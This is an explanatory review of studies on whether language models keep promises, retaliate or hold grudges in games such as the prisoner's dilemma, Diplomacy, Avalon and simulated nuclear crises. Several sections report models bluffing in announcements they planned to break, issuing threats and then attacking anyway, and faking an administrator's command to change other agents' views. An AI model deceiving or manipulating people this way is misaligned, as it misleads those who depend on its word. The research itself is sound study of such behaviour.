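Suppose the opponent plays tit-for-tat, and each player scores 3 points in a round of mutual cooperation and 1 in a round of mutual defection. If only one player defects, the defector scores 5 and the other player 0. Cooperating in all ten rounds scores 30 points, defecting only in the last round scores 32, and defecting in the last two scores 30. Gemini's timing was therefore ideal against such an opponent, while a player who cooperated to the end gave up 2 points.

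Claude's 57% may not reflect any reaction to the final round. Its usual responses to cooperation and defection would produce the same figure if its opponents cooperated in about 60% of ninth rounds. Affonso suggests that such models may value cooperation for its own sake, but acknowledges that they may not apply backward induction to these games.

Cooperating in a known last round of the prisoner's dilemma resembles keeping a promise when breaking it would earn more. The game can't show in the same way whether a model would give up payoff for revenge, because defecting always earns more in the current round. A model that retaliates in the last round by defecting against a player who cheated it also raises its own payoff.

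A model's developer is also a poor guide to its behavior. Among OpenAI's small models, cooperation fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, while among Google's Flash models it rose from 8.3% to 56.8%. Someone who had learned how one version responds to betrayal could not count on the next version to respond the same way, which weakens any deterrent effect.

### The chance of another round

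In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) ran seven tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma and collected nearly 32,000 decisions from language models, each with a short written reason. In most tournaments, two models played against ten programmed strategies, including tit-for-tat and grim trigger. After each of five phases, successful players gained copies and unsuccessful ones lost them. Every match could end after any round, with a probability stated in the prompt.

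The chance that a match ends after each round should affect the choice of a player who calculates expected payoffs. With the same payoffs and an opponent who plays grim trigger, a 25% chance of ending means a match lasts four rounds on average. Steady cooperation then earns an average of 12 points, while defecting from the start earns 8, with 5 in the first round and 1 in each later round. If the chance of ending is 75%, cooperation earns 4 and defection about 5.3. Defection becomes the better choice when the chance of ending exceeds one half.

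| Chance of ending after each round | Gemini 2.5 Flash: cooperation overall | Gemini 2.5 Flash: cooperation after betrayal | GPT-4o mini: cooperation overall | GPT-4o mini: cooperation after betrayal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85.2% | 3.4% | 87.6% | 15.5% |
| 25% | 76.8% | 1.7% | 87.1% | 18.5% |
| 75% | 2.2% | 0% | 95.7% | 16.7% |

"After betrayal" here means that the model had cooperated in the previous round while its opponent defected. In another tournament, the models faced only other language models, a program that tried to infer its opponent's strategy, and a random player. Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku cooperated after 62.6% of betrayals, GPT-4o mini after 47.3% and Gemini after 9.1%. All three models are small and now old, and Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once.

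Gemini's behaviour is consistent with calculation. It cooperated when the prospect of future rounds made cooperation worthwhile and almost stopped when it did not, whether or not anyone had betrayed it. A person who cooperates because defecting would make them feel guilty would still have a reason to cooperate with a trustworthy partner in a short match. Commitment is not needed to explain the part of Gemini's behaviour that changes with the likelihood of further rounds. This sensitivity doesn't rule out emotion, since people also cooperate more when a game is likely to continue.

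GPT-4o mini seems to have kept cooperating when this no longer benefited it because it misjudged the odds, although the behavior looks like a stronger commitment that accepts a loss. One of its written reasons included the 75% chance that the game would end, but still justified cooperating because this could foster trust in later rounds. The mistake hurt GPT-4o mini in that tournament, where it died out while Gemini grew from 2 of the 24 players to 16.

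Even a correct response to the odds may not require much calculation. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) tested Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models in a public goods game. The models contributed more when the game had no fixed end than when it did, but did not cut their contributions in an announced last round. Teo concludes that they had retrieved a general association between open-ended games and cooperation rather than working backwards from the end. Gemini 3 Pro's sudden defection in round ten shows that some newer models do respond to the last round, but textbooks commonly advise defecting then, so this may also be retrieved.

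### Announcing one thing and doing another

In games, language models often announce one action and take another, and they have usually planned to do so. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) separated intention, announcement and action by having each agent, in every round, write a private plan, announce an action to the group, read the other announcements and then act. The agents ran on GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, and played six games in groups of five for ten rounds.

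Averaged across the games in which all five agents used the same model, agents broke about 49% of their announcements. In about 79% of these cases, the agent had already chosen a different action in its private plan, so most broken announcements were bluffs from the start. At most about 10% of all announcements were therefore sincere when made and broken later, and only these resemble the commitment problem.

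These averages combine widely different results. Claude broke none of its announcements in a game that rewarded everyone according to the group's lowest effort, but it broke 62% in a game where somebody had to volunteer for the good of the rest. In the effort game, an agent that expects the others to do as they say has no reason to break its own word, so perfect honesty there requires no commitment. The share of breaches that were planned also varied, and was below 5% for GPT-5.2 in the volunteering game.

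A broken announcement can also benefit the group rather than betray it. In the diner's dilemma, five people split a restaurant bill equally and each chooses a cheap or an expensive dish. Everyone earns 3 if all order the cheap dish and 2 if all order the expensive one, but if only one person orders the expensive dish, that person earns 6.80 and the others earn 1.80 each. GPT-5.2 broke 97% of its announcements by promising the cheap dish and ordering the expensive one. Llama broke 98% by announcing the expensive dish and ordering the cheap one, which left the whole group better off.

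Agents sometimes became honest without becoming more cooperative. When Claude and GPT-5.2 shared a table, both at first announced the cheap dish and ordered the expensive one. By the fourth round, both still ordered the expensive dish but announced it truthfully. Their ratings of each other's trustworthiness rose from about 1.3 to 4 out of 5, while their earnings stayed at 2.

Claude's behaviour in the public goods game looks more like commitment. By the last round, each agent was contributing about 2 of its 5 tokens, judging by the payoffs, and agents broke only 8% of their announcements. But the agents were not told when the game would end, so an agent could have been protecting its reputation for later rounds.

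The prompts may have encouraged deceit. Each agent was told to maximise its outcome and was asked separately what it planned to do and what it would say. Before the final choice, it was also reminded of its private plan, which made it more likely to follow that plan. Shi and colleagues caution that a written plan may not reflect the process that produced the choice.

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026), a companion study by three of the same researchers, graded how models explained breaking their announcements in one-shot games. The grades ranged from choosing the best action without mentioning that the model had announced a different one to reasoning openly about manipulating the other players, and neither extreme resembles guilt.

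### Changing the record of past play

A language model's memory of a game is usually text in its prompt, so researchers can shorten or rewrite it. In *The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), seven open-weight models played four games against copies of themselves for up to 500 rounds. After each round, the game had a 99% chance of continuing. The models could see between 0 and 80 previous rounds.

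Most models cooperated very little in the public goods and trust games without a record of earlier rounds. In the public goods game, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B cooperated 2.9% of the time without a record and 100% of the time with a record of one earlier round. But cooperation fell with longer records in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, and stayed at 95% or higher in the other ten. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92% of the time with a record of two earlier rounds and 21% of the time with a record of 80.

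The researchers then kept the record at 80 rounds but replaced 78 of them with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. All five models tested this way cooperated substantially more in the trust game, so the record's content, rather than its length, had lowered cooperation. Whoever controls an agent's memory can therefore end its apparent grudge, or perhaps create one, by editing the record.

Dependence on memory does not by itself rule out something like anger, since people also need to remember an injury to resent it. But the invented record changed both players' moves, so a model might have been responding to its partner's defections or continuing a pattern that included its own. Changing only the partner's moves, and then only the model's, would help to separate these explanations.

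The models' written reasoning shows little sign of growing anger. As records grew longer, words about betrayal and risk stayed about as common, while words about trust and cooperation became rarer. Removing the written reasoning generally reduced the damage that long records did to cooperation. In the most extreme case, Llama 3.3 70B cooperated 6.9% of the time when it reasoned first and 100% when it did not. Deliberation seems to affect some models in the opposite way from people, who tend to accept more low offers in ultimatum experiments after a delay. The models' reasoning often listed past defections, which may have made another defection look justified.

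Liu, Li and colleagues also removed the pattern with further training. They trained Mistral 7B, another open-weight model, on examples of forward-looking reasoning from the public goods game. This raised its cooperation in the trust game with 80 rounds of history from 35% to 100%, even though the training examples did not include that game. But 98% of the examples ended in cooperation, so the model may have learned to cooperate rather than to think ahead.

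### Refusing and punishing at a cost

The one-shot ultimatum game directly tests for unprofitable retaliation, which takes the form of refusing an offer. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) induced an emotion unrelated to the offer, then offered models less than half of various sums and asked for a one-word answer. Most models refused more often after induced sadness or disgust than in a neutral condition, as people do. The paper warns that this may reflect the many published descriptions of the effect in people. Affonso also included the ultimatum game, but the main results concern offers rather than refusals. Anthropic's models offered 40–50% of the sum.

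Evidence on costly punishment is more detailed, though it comes from older models. In *Outraged AI*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2025) had 4,068 simulated agents watch one player divide 30 points with another. Each agent had 10 points of its own and could give up between 0 and 9 of them to wipe out the divider's earnings. The game was anonymous and played only once, so agents could not gain later from punishing. The agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and o3-mini and DeepSeek's V3 and R1.

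All four models punished unfair divisions more often than human participants did. Their punishment rose sharply once a division was slightly unequal, at 16 points to 14, and then barely changed as the inequality grew. People punished more as unfairness grew and less as punishment became more expensive. The models were generally less sensitive to the price, and GPT-3.5 punished more when it had to pay more. GPT-3.5's willingness to pay a high price looks more like a failure to take the price into account than like commitment.

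The agents were also bystanders, so they were enforcing a rule, as in the experiments with poisonous berries, rather than avenging an injury to themselves. A person who punishes gives up money she could have spent, but the price the model paid existed only in the prompt.

The models punished more when they were asked to rate how pleasant and how intense their feelings were. Liu, Dai and colleagues see this as evidence that emotion guides the decision. The effect could also come from consistent writing, because a model that has just reported a strongly negative feeling will tend to continue with a matching action. They used a maths question to check whether giving any numbers would have the same effect, but they ran that comparison with people rather than models.

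Other agents have declined to punish because of the cost. *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025) quotes an agent in a public goods game that identified the lowest contributor but decided that spending 10 tokens to take 30 from that player was "not optimal in this round." *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) reports that models trained to reason at length became free-riders in public goods games, in a study where players could also punish and reward each other. If the game has further rounds, even frequent punishment may be strategic.

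No published study appears to have tested a language model in the impunity game, where only the responder loses money by refusing an offer, or in its private version. There is also no clear evidence on whether, in a round they know is the last, models will pay to punish someone who has cheated them.

### What the prompt can create

The first version of *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) compared models' cooperation in a 15-round prisoner's dilemma with the prediction for players who know when the game will end. According to a correction, the prompt had shown only the current round number. The models cooperated about 90% of the time through round 15, but they had no information that it was the last round, so the result doesn't show whether they would give up a certain gain to stay loyal.

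The agents in *Outraged AI* received personas before they played, so their punishment may partly be role-play, with the model predicting what such a character would do. Punishment would be even weaker evidence of a disposition of the model's own if the prompt told it to be angry, because it could follow that instruction without having any such disposition.

It is harder to rule out that the models are imitating advice from their training data. Payne and Alloui-Cros used uncertain endings and matches between language models so that the models could not copy the exact answer from published studies. But a model can still apply familiar advice to new opponents, and "return cooperation, punish defection" is some of the most familiar advice in game theory. A stronger test would use unfamiliar games in which following this advice lowers a player's score, and check whether the model retaliates anyway.

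Many prompts also tell models to maximise their own points. A model that accepts a loss to punish another player is then disobeying its instructions, so a lack of costly revenge may show only that the model followed them. Repeating the tests without a stated goal would show how much of the self-interested behaviour comes from the model rather than the prompt.

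## Betrayal, grudges and trust repair among AI agents playing Diplomacy

In the board game Diplomacy, a player who breaks a promise usually has to keep dealing with the victim. A game lasts long enough for the victim to hold a grudge and for the offender to try to make amends.

In Diplomacy, seven players each control one of the European powers on the eve of the First World War: Austria-Hungary, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia and Turkey. The map has 75 provinces, 34 of which contain supply centres. Each power starts with three or four centres and can keep at most one army or fleet for each centre it holds. The first to hold 18 centres wins. Before each round of moves, the players talk in private and can promise one another anything, but no agreement is binding. They then write their orders in secret, and all the orders take effect at once.

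These rules reward both alliance and betrayal. A unit cannot drive out another without support from a second unit, which may belong to another player, so a power without allies makes little progress. But only one player can reach 18 centres, and an ally who trusts you leaves the shared border thinly defended. Suppose France promises to leave Munich alone, and Germany sends the army guarding it to fight Russia. If France marches into Munich, Germany finds out only when the players reveal their orders. Both would have gained if Germany could have relied on France's promise, but France gains more in that round by breaking it.

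People sometimes keep their promises until a crucial moment near the end of a game and then break one, according to *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy* (Kramár, Eccles and colleagues, 2022). Outright lies are rare. For *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues asked human players to mark every lie they told in 24 games, and the players marked 45 of the roughly 2,300 messages they sent each other, or about 2%.

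### Agents that make contracts

Kramár and colleagues started with agents that had learned to play without communicating, first by imitating people and then through reinforcement learning. The agents could estimate each player's chance of winning from any position. The researchers then stopped training them and added two ways for them to make agreements.

In the simpler one, two agents can agree to leave each other's units and supply centres alone for the next turn. Each simulates the turn with and without this peace, and offers it if peace would improve its own chance of winning. The agreement takes effect if both offer it.

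In the other, a contract fixes every order both sides will give in the next turn. Each agent proposes one contract to each of the others, then chooses one from those it has made or received. Two agents have a deal only if they choose the same contract. To find contracts the other side might accept, the agents look for the one with the highest product of the two sides' gains, a rule known as the Nash bargaining solution.

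Suppose France and Germany would each have a 10% chance of winning without a deal. One contract would raise France's chance to 16% and Germany's to 12%, so the product of their gains is 6 × 2 = 12. Another would raise both to 14%, for a product of 4 × 4 = 16. Both contracts add 8 percentage points in total, but the agents prefer the second because it divides the gain equally.

When contracts were binding, agents using the peace agreement won up to 56% more often than agents that could not negotiate, and agents using contracts that fixed every order won up to 2.49 times as often.

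Kramár and colleagues then let some agents break their contracts. A simple deviator signs a contract, then chooses its orders as if it had not signed it. A conditional deviator assumes that its partner will keep the contract, works out the best response, and breaks the contract whenever that improves its chances. Conditional deviators won two to three times as often as agents that always kept their contracts, and even simple deviators had a large advantage.

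### Two ways to punish

The researchers designed two kinds of agent to defend against deviators. Both behave honestly and cooperate until another agent breaks a contract with them.

The first kind, the binary negotiator, then refuses every further agreement with the offender until the end of the game. It withdraws the benefits of cooperation but does not go out of its way to do harm. The second kind, the sanctioning agent, tries to make the offender lose. After the breach, it chooses the orders with the highest value of:

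own chance of winning − α × offender's chance of winning

Kramár and colleagues set α to 1, so after a breach the agent gives the same weight to lowering the offender's chance of winning as to raising its own. Suppose one set of orders would give the agent a 20% chance of winning and the offender 30%, while another would give them 15% and 10%. Before the breach, the agent chooses the first set. Afterward, it subtracts the offender's chance from its own, so the first set scores −10 and the second scores 5. It then chooses the second set, giving up 5 percentage points of its own chance to lower the offender's by 20.

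This is close to the formula for anger in the frustration model, in which a player gives up money to reduce the payoff of someone it blames. But the sanctioning agent's hostility never fades and does not depend on how badly the breach hurt the agent. It responds to a trivial violation in the first year the same way it responds to a breach that loses it half its territory.

Binary negotiators greatly reduced the deviators' advantage and sometimes reversed it. Sanctioning agents were a stronger defence. When they outnumbered the deviators, a deviator won much less often than a sanctioning agent did. Sanctioning hurt the sanctioning agents more when deviators were common.

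The designers built in the inclination to punish by writing the formula, choosing α and making the hostility last until the end of the game. The experiment therefore shows how vengefulness changes other agents' incentives, but not that training would produce it. Further learning might remove it. Kramár and colleagues found that a population of sanctioning agents is only close to an equilibrium, because an agent may gain by ceasing to punish or by breaking contracts itself. According to the commitment theory, anger prevents such second thoughts in people, whereas these agents had none because their learning was frozen.

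### Do deviators learn to keep their word?

Kramár and colleagues also tested a deviator that honoured every contract until the immediate gain from breaking one was large enough and the other players' ability to retaliate was low enough. From then on, it behaved like a conditional deviator. To find the best values for these two thresholds, they ran more than 40,000 games with each combination against six sanctioning agents.

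The best deviator kept 99.8% of its peace agreements and 99.7% of the contracts that fixed every order. In games where it broke its word, it did so on average at turn 82 of 101 with peace agreements and turn 93 of 110 with the other contracts, and it won about 53% of those games. Across all games, its advantage over a sanctioning agent was 1.7% with peace agreements and 1% with the other contracts. If every game has one winner, a 1.7% advantage means winning about 14.5% of games, compared with 14.25% for each opponent.

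Punishment therefore made the deviator almost perfectly honest, but did not make it value keeping its promises. It behaved like the calculating person in Fessler and Quintelier's objection. An opponent could watch it keep hundreds of contracts without learning that it would break the next one.

The result also shows a limit to vengefulness as a deterrent. The sanctioning agents were as determined to retaliate near the end of the game as at the start, but a victim with few armies and few turns left can do little harm. The deviator learned very little compared with a person who discovers that cheating provokes revenge. The search adjusted only two numbers, and the deviator could not recognise a sanctioning agent before provoking it.

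### Cicero and the value of an honest reputation

Kramár's agents exchanged formal contracts, whereas Meta's program Cicero negotiated with people in ordinary English. In *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022) described it as a language model combined with a strategic planning system. Meta reported that Cicero played 40 online games against 82 people and scored more than twice the human average.

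Accounts differed on how honest Cicero was. Vice's *Meta's Board Gaming AI Learned Not To Lie* reported that the designers had made it totally honest, because skilled players gain more from reliable allies than from lies. The Conversation's *An AI named Cicero can beat humans in Diplomacy* also said it always played honestly, but warned that opponents who knew this could exploit it. Rock Paper Shotgun's *Meta's new AI can beat human players at Diplomacy* quotes a more cautious claim from the developer Mike Lewis, who wrote that Cicero was "designed to never intentionally backstab", but that "sometimes it changes its mind".

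A commitment is meant to prevent a change of mind. On each turn, Cicero predicted every player's moves from the conversation so far and then looked for a better plan of its own. If it sincerely promised support and then found a better use for the army, its ally was no better off than if Cicero had lied.

To measure how often this happened, Wongkamjan and colleagues trained software to extract the moves that players had agreed to in their messages, then compared these with the players' orders. By this measure, Cicero broke a commitment in 0.76% of its messages to people, while people did so in 1.5% of their messages to each other. The measure is crude, since only about half of the breaches the software flagged in a check were real, but it provides no evidence that Cicero was less reliable than people.

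Cicero's human opponents suspected that 14.4% of its messages were lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from other people. They also correctly identified only five of the lies that people told each other. Honesty is useful as a commitment only if others recognise it, and these players mostly did not.

Cicero seems to have won through tactics rather than talk. It won 20 of the 24 games, though it filled 99 of the 168 seats and so would have won about 14 if every seat had been equally likely to win. The strongest sign of its tactical skill is how much better it did than people playing the same power. As Austria, for example, Cicero finished with an average of 7.9 supply centres, compared with 1.0 for people.

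Wongkamjan and colleagues also ran 180 games between copies of Cicero, in which three of the seven players could send messages. The best form of communication gained a player only 0.2 supply centres more than sending random messages from old games, not a significant difference. Playing as France rather than Russia gained a player 2.8 centres. Cicero was less persuasive than people. When people suggested a move that another person had not planned, they succeeded 21.1% of the time, compared with 10.9% for Cicero.

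Andrew Goff, a Diplomacy champion who worked with Meta on Cicero, saw its lack of vengefulness as a strength. Screenshot's *Meta’s new AI can deceive and beat humans* quotes him as saying that human players start "getting motivated by revenge and CICERO never does that". The commitment theory predicts that this is also a weakness, because other players risk less when they cheat an agent that never takes revenge.

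There is some evidence that people lie more to an agent they believe holds no grudges. People marked 273 of their messages to Cicero as lies, compared with 45 to other people, and Wongkamjan and colleagues suggest that they lied to Cicero because they believed it held no grudges. But people sent Cicero more than twice as many messages, so the difference in rates is smaller. They marked about 5% of their messages to Cicero as lies, and about 2% of those to people. The software also found slightly fewer broken commitments towards Cicero than towards people. Some players may instead have lied to Cicero because they felt less guilty about lying to a machine.

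### Language models with a private diary

Cicero learned from tens of thousands of human games. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2026) presents a harness that lets general-purpose language models play without special training. The harness turns the board into text, lists the legal orders and passes messages between players. Even small models can complete a game, although the game rejected 6% to 14% of the tested models' orders.

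The harness also gives the models a memory. After each round of talks, it prompts a model to rate its relationship with every other power as Enemy, Unfriendly, Neutral, Friendly or Ally, and to summarise what the players agreed and whether it intends to keep its side. The model won't see the full conversation when it chooses its orders, so the harness instructs it to pass on key information to its "future self". The harness puts the relationship labels, goals and recent entries from a private diary into later prompts.

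Duffy and colleagues tracked the promises of four models, each of which played eight games as France. One copy of OpenAI's GPT-4o identified the promises in their messages, and another judged whether the next orders kept them. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash broke 35.2% of its promises on average, and Kimi-K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, broke 51.2%. These figures are not comparable with the 1.5% for people, which is a share of all messages rather than of promises. The rates varied widely with what the model had promised:

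| Model | Not to attack | To stay neutral | To attack together | To support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18.9% broken | 10.4% | 59.8% | 65.8% |
| Kimi-K2 | 49.3% broken | 29.9% | 61.6% | 71.8% |
| Qwen3 | 34.1% broken | 25.3% | 62.3% | 74.4% |
| Mistral Small | 28.7% broken | 23.2% | 78.1% | 76.0% |

Duffy and colleagues suggest that models break the promises that would most limit their freedom. A simpler explanation is that promises of support are harder to keep. A player can stay neutral by doing nothing, but supporting an ally requires a valid order that matches the ally's move. With simple prompts, Mistral Small ordered 58.9% of its units to stay put. The judge counted a failure to act as a broken promise, so some of these "betrayals" were probably incompetence. The rates for promises not to attack are better evidence of differences in reliability, because breaking one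 usually requires an action.

Another comparison offers tentative evidence that promises can restrain a model. OpenAI's o3 stayed on good terms with other players even as its army grew, and Duffy and colleagues wondered whether this made it reluctant to attack its allies. When they removed all communication, o3 beat Kimi-K2 by 3.1 points on their scoring system, a significant difference. With communication, it led by only 0.65. This is consistent with o3 staying loyal to its allies even when that lowered its score. But Kimi-K2 may also have gained more from talking, for example by threatening weaker players.

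An earlier version of the paper (Duffy et al., 2025) describes two of Kimi-K2's games. In one, the model played France and threatened Italy with war unless Italy withdrew two armies. Italy, played by a weaker model, gave in, but France invaded anyway in the spring of 1908.

In the other game, Kimi-K2 played Turkey against o3's Russia. It gave up Constantinople, which it could have defended, in return for a ceasefire, and Russia then attacked Ankara. Near the end, o3 offered Turkey an "honourable exit" and a promise not to pester it "in any future games" if it disbanded its last fleet. Kimi-K2 accepted and passed on information about Italy's plans as a parting gift.

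Turkey was about to leave the game and had nothing left to lose, so it had a chance to retaliate without gaining anything. A vengeful player would have used the fleet to help Russia's enemies, but the model did the opposite. This is only one game, which the researchers chose because it was striking. Different models, powers and positions could also explain the contrast with the attack on Italy, so the two games don't show that Kimi-K2 respects strength.

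### Apologising to six enemies

Duffy and colleagues also tested how a distrusted player might win others over. They created a position in which all six other powers regarded Turkey as an enemy, and told the model playing Turkey to improve those relationships in one round of negotiation. It had to use one of six methods: reasoning, apologizing sincerely, lying, appealing to empathy, appealing to fairness, or faking an administrator's command to obey. Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4.1-mini each tried every method 20 times.

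An attempt succeeded if another power changed Turkey's label from Enemy to anything better. Apologies and lies worked better than appeals to reason, empathy or fairness, which rarely succeeded. Gemini and DeepSeek were the most persuasive, while GPT-4.1-mini achieved little without the fake command. That command succeeded about as often as the best of the other methods and improved relationships by more than twice as much.

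One small model, Mistral Small, played all six of the other powers, so the experiment shows only what persuades that model. Nobody had told it to resist fake commands, and a model that obeys any message marked as coming from an administrator may also accept any apology.

The apologies also differed from human ones because the prompt told the model to be sincere. The "sincere apology" was therefore sincere only in that its text expressed regret. Turkey gave up nothing to make it, although in experiments with people an apology is more convincing when the wrongdoer makes a sacrifice. The success of lying suggests that Mistral Small did not check Turkey's claims against its conduct. Among agents like this, a cheat can apologize without giving anything up, and the apology works nearly as well as any other story, so it does not distinguish agents that will behave better from those that won't.

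The experiment also measured trust only by the label each power gave Turkey. A power might call Turkey "Unfriendly" instead of "Enemy" and still attack it in the same turn. Testing whether an apology had repaired trust would have required following the powers' orders over the next few years of the game and checking whether Turkey kept its word.

Diplomacy players who apologise tend to do well. Li, Ng and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, used a language model to label eight tactics in a large collection of human games. Apologising in a given year correlated with gaining supply centres that year (correlation 0.18). But the other seven tactics, including compliments and plain discussion of moves, also correlated with success. Players who wrote more used every tactic more, so apologies may have been a sign of an active negotiator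 rather than a cause of the gains.

Li and colleagues then had three open-weight models write replies in 1,000 real negotiations and compared their tactics with those of people. Further training on 18,420 messages from successful human negotiators brought the models' tactics closer to people's, with especially clear changes in apologies, compliments and rapport-building. This shows that a model can easily learn when to apologise without acquiring anything like guilt. The training rewarded matching what people had written, whether or not the writer later behaved better, and the researchers did not test whether the trained models kept more promises or won more games.

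### Hostility that outlasts its use

A grudge is hostility that continues after it has stopped being useful. Distrust and retaliation alone are not enough to show one, since a power that has just lost a province to a former ally has good reason to fight back, and refusing to believe a known liar is ordinary caution. To identify a grudge, researchers need to show that the victim still refuses to work with the betrayer when it would do better by cooperating.

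Kramár's sanctioning agents do bear grudges in this sense, but only because the designers gave them a formula that doesn't allow forgiveness. None of these studies shows that a language model does. Duffy and colleagues' results suggest that the models' hostility depends heavily on their own strength. As models captured more supply centres, all except Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 rated their relationships with other players lower. The earlier version of the paper also reports that the other players' ratings of the models stayed more neutral, and that models wrote more aggressively as their armies grew.

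If resentment explained these ratings, they would be lowest among players who had lost territory to a former friend. A growing power has another reason to call everyone an enemy, since it needs their supply centres to win and no longer needs their help. Qwen3's messages became more aggressive as games went on, and this too could come from growing strength as easily as from growing anger.

Even if a model did stay hostile, the harness could be the cause. Once the model has labelled Russia an enemy, the harness repeats that label in later prompts until the model changes it, along with diary entries that explain why. In the experiment with Turkey, the researchers created hostility without any betrayal by setting up a position in which every other power already regarded Turkey as an enemy. Rewriting the record of past rounds had a similarly large effect in the previous section's repeated games,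 where it restored cooperation.

Including past orders in a model's prompt can also prolong a conflict. Duffy and colleagues noticed that orders from earlier rounds influenced the models' new ones, and the models gave more successful orders when the prompt left this history out. A model that attacked Russia last year may therefore attack it again partly because the prompt includes the earlier attack, and not because of anything Russia did.

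An opponent considering betraying a model with a diary faces the model and its diary together, so a hostile note can deter betrayal whether or not the model itself has any lasting state. But the grudge ends with the game unless the harness carries the notes over. When o3 promised not to pester Turkey in future games, it had no way to remember the promise.

### Reputation from one game to the next

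Some experiments do carry memories between games. In *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories* (Ellawela, 2026), agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 played The Resistance: Avalon, in which a few players secretly belong to an evil team and try to sabotage group missions. At the end of each game, each agent learned everyone's role and was prompted to write notes on the others. The agents received these notes in the next game.

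This setting could reveal a grudge quite clearly, because the harness assigned roles at random for each game. A player who sabotaged the last mission was therefore no more likely than before to be evil in the next game. Other players could learn from how someone behaves when evil, but they had nothing to gain from shunning that player merely for having been evil last time.

Reputation seemed to matter in a series of 50 games among the same five agents. Ellawela counted how often the notes from the first 20 games described each agent with words such as "trustworthy" and "reliable". In the remaining 30 games, the two agents with the best reputations joined 45.6% more mission teams than the two with the worst. The gap was still 38% when Ellawela left out teams that agents had chosen for themselves.

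This is weak evidence of resentment. The agents mostly praised players who had been on the good team. They called Bob "straightforward" 27 times when he had been good and never when he had been evil, so an agent's reputation depended partly on luck. That would make the extra invitations unjustified, as one would expect from a grudge or misplaced gratitude. But the comparison involves only four agents in one series, and their names never changed, so a habit of choosing Alice, who had the best reputation, would produce the same pattern.

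The agents also sometimes questioned their own habits. In game 35, Bob warned that relying on past games "can be a trap" if a trusted player was evil this time, and Eve suggested choosing a new pair. Someone with a real grudge would be less willing to set aside old suspicions. Memory may also have helped the evil team's opponents. In matched sets of 60 games, the evil team won 40 with memory and 48 without it, though a difference of that size could be chance.

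The evil players could also exploit trust. When Ellawela let the agents reason for longer, evil players passed an early mission before sabotaging a later one in 9 of 12 games. With little reasoning, they did so in none of the 6 matching games and in 36% of a larger set. Kramár's best deviator likewise behaved well until it could gain from betrayal, although Ellawela's evil players were prompted to deceive.

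Switching memory on and off helps separate the model's behaviour from what the harness stores. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) describes an experiment in which 20 agents share resources and the experimenters can choose whether each agent sees a summary of how truthful its neighbours have been. But turning off the whole memory removes useful warnings along with grievances, so a test for a grudge has to remove memories more selectively.

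### A test for a grudge

Duffy and colleagues have already developed a suitable method. They replay a single turn of Diplomacy 30 to 120 times, which uses about an eightieth of the text that whole games would need. Researchers could choose a position in which a former ally betrayed the model two game years earlier, but a new alliance with that power would now improve the model's chances.

Researchers would then replay the turn with four different histories. The first would record the actual betrayal, and the second would attribute it to a different power, with the board unchanged. The third would keep the betrayal but remove the Enemy label and the diary entries about it, and the fourth would include the hostile notes without any betrayal. If the model refused the alliance only when the notes were present, the harness would be sustaining the hostility. If it refused whenever this particular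 power had betrayed it, even without the notes, the model itself would be responding to the betrayal.

The model could still have a strategic reason to refuse, because a power that has cheated once may cheat again. Binding contracts, like those in Kramár and colleagues' first experiments, would remove that risk. Suppose a binding contract would raise the victim's chance of winning from 10% to 15% and the betrayer's from 10% to 18%. An agent that maximized only its own chance of winning would sign, but a sanctioning agent with α set to 1 would refuse, because its score would fall from 0 to −3. A language model that signed the contract with any other power but refused it with its betrayer would be giving up a better chance of winning to deny the betrayer a larger gain.

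## Threats and feigned irrationality in simulated nuclear crises

A nuclear threat is especially hard to make believable because carrying it out could destroy the country that made it. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) cast language models as the leaders of rival nuclear powers to see how they handle such threats. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, all since replaced by newer models, played 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each pair met six times, and each model played a copy of itself once.

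The two fictional states loosely resemble the Cold War superpowers. Alpha has more nuclear weapons, and Beta has the larger army. On each turn, both leaders simultaneously choose one of 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war, an attack on the enemy's capital and cities. The side that chooses the more forceful option gains territory, and a large enough lead wins the game. Nine games could last up to 40 turns, while the other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns.

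### Comparing signals with actions

In each turn, a model first reflects on the situation and on how far it can believe its opponent, then forecasts the opponent's next move. Finally, it publicly signals an intended action and privately chooses its actual one, which may differ.

Recording the models' announcements separately from their actions makes credibility measurable, because both the opponent and the researcher can check each announcement against what followed. Actions alone would show only how aggressive a model was. Payne also had the models rate whether their opponents' signals matched their actions and whether their opponents had the resolve to follow through on threats and stated aims.

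| Model | Action matched signal | Went further | Fell short | Signals rated highly credible / not credible | Resolve rated highly credible / not credible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 71.7% | 17.8% | 10.5% | 51% / 8% | 46% / 3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 75.3% | 9.9% | 14.8% | 52% / 9% | 51% / 5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50.0% | 24.2% | 25.8% | 21% / 21% | 26% / 20% |

Opponents' ratings matched the models' records fairly well, including Gemini's record of unreliability. But Claude and GPT-5.2 received almost equal ratings, although when their actions departed from their announcements, Claude usually did more than it had announced and GPT-5.2 usually did less. That difference matters a great deal for making threats.

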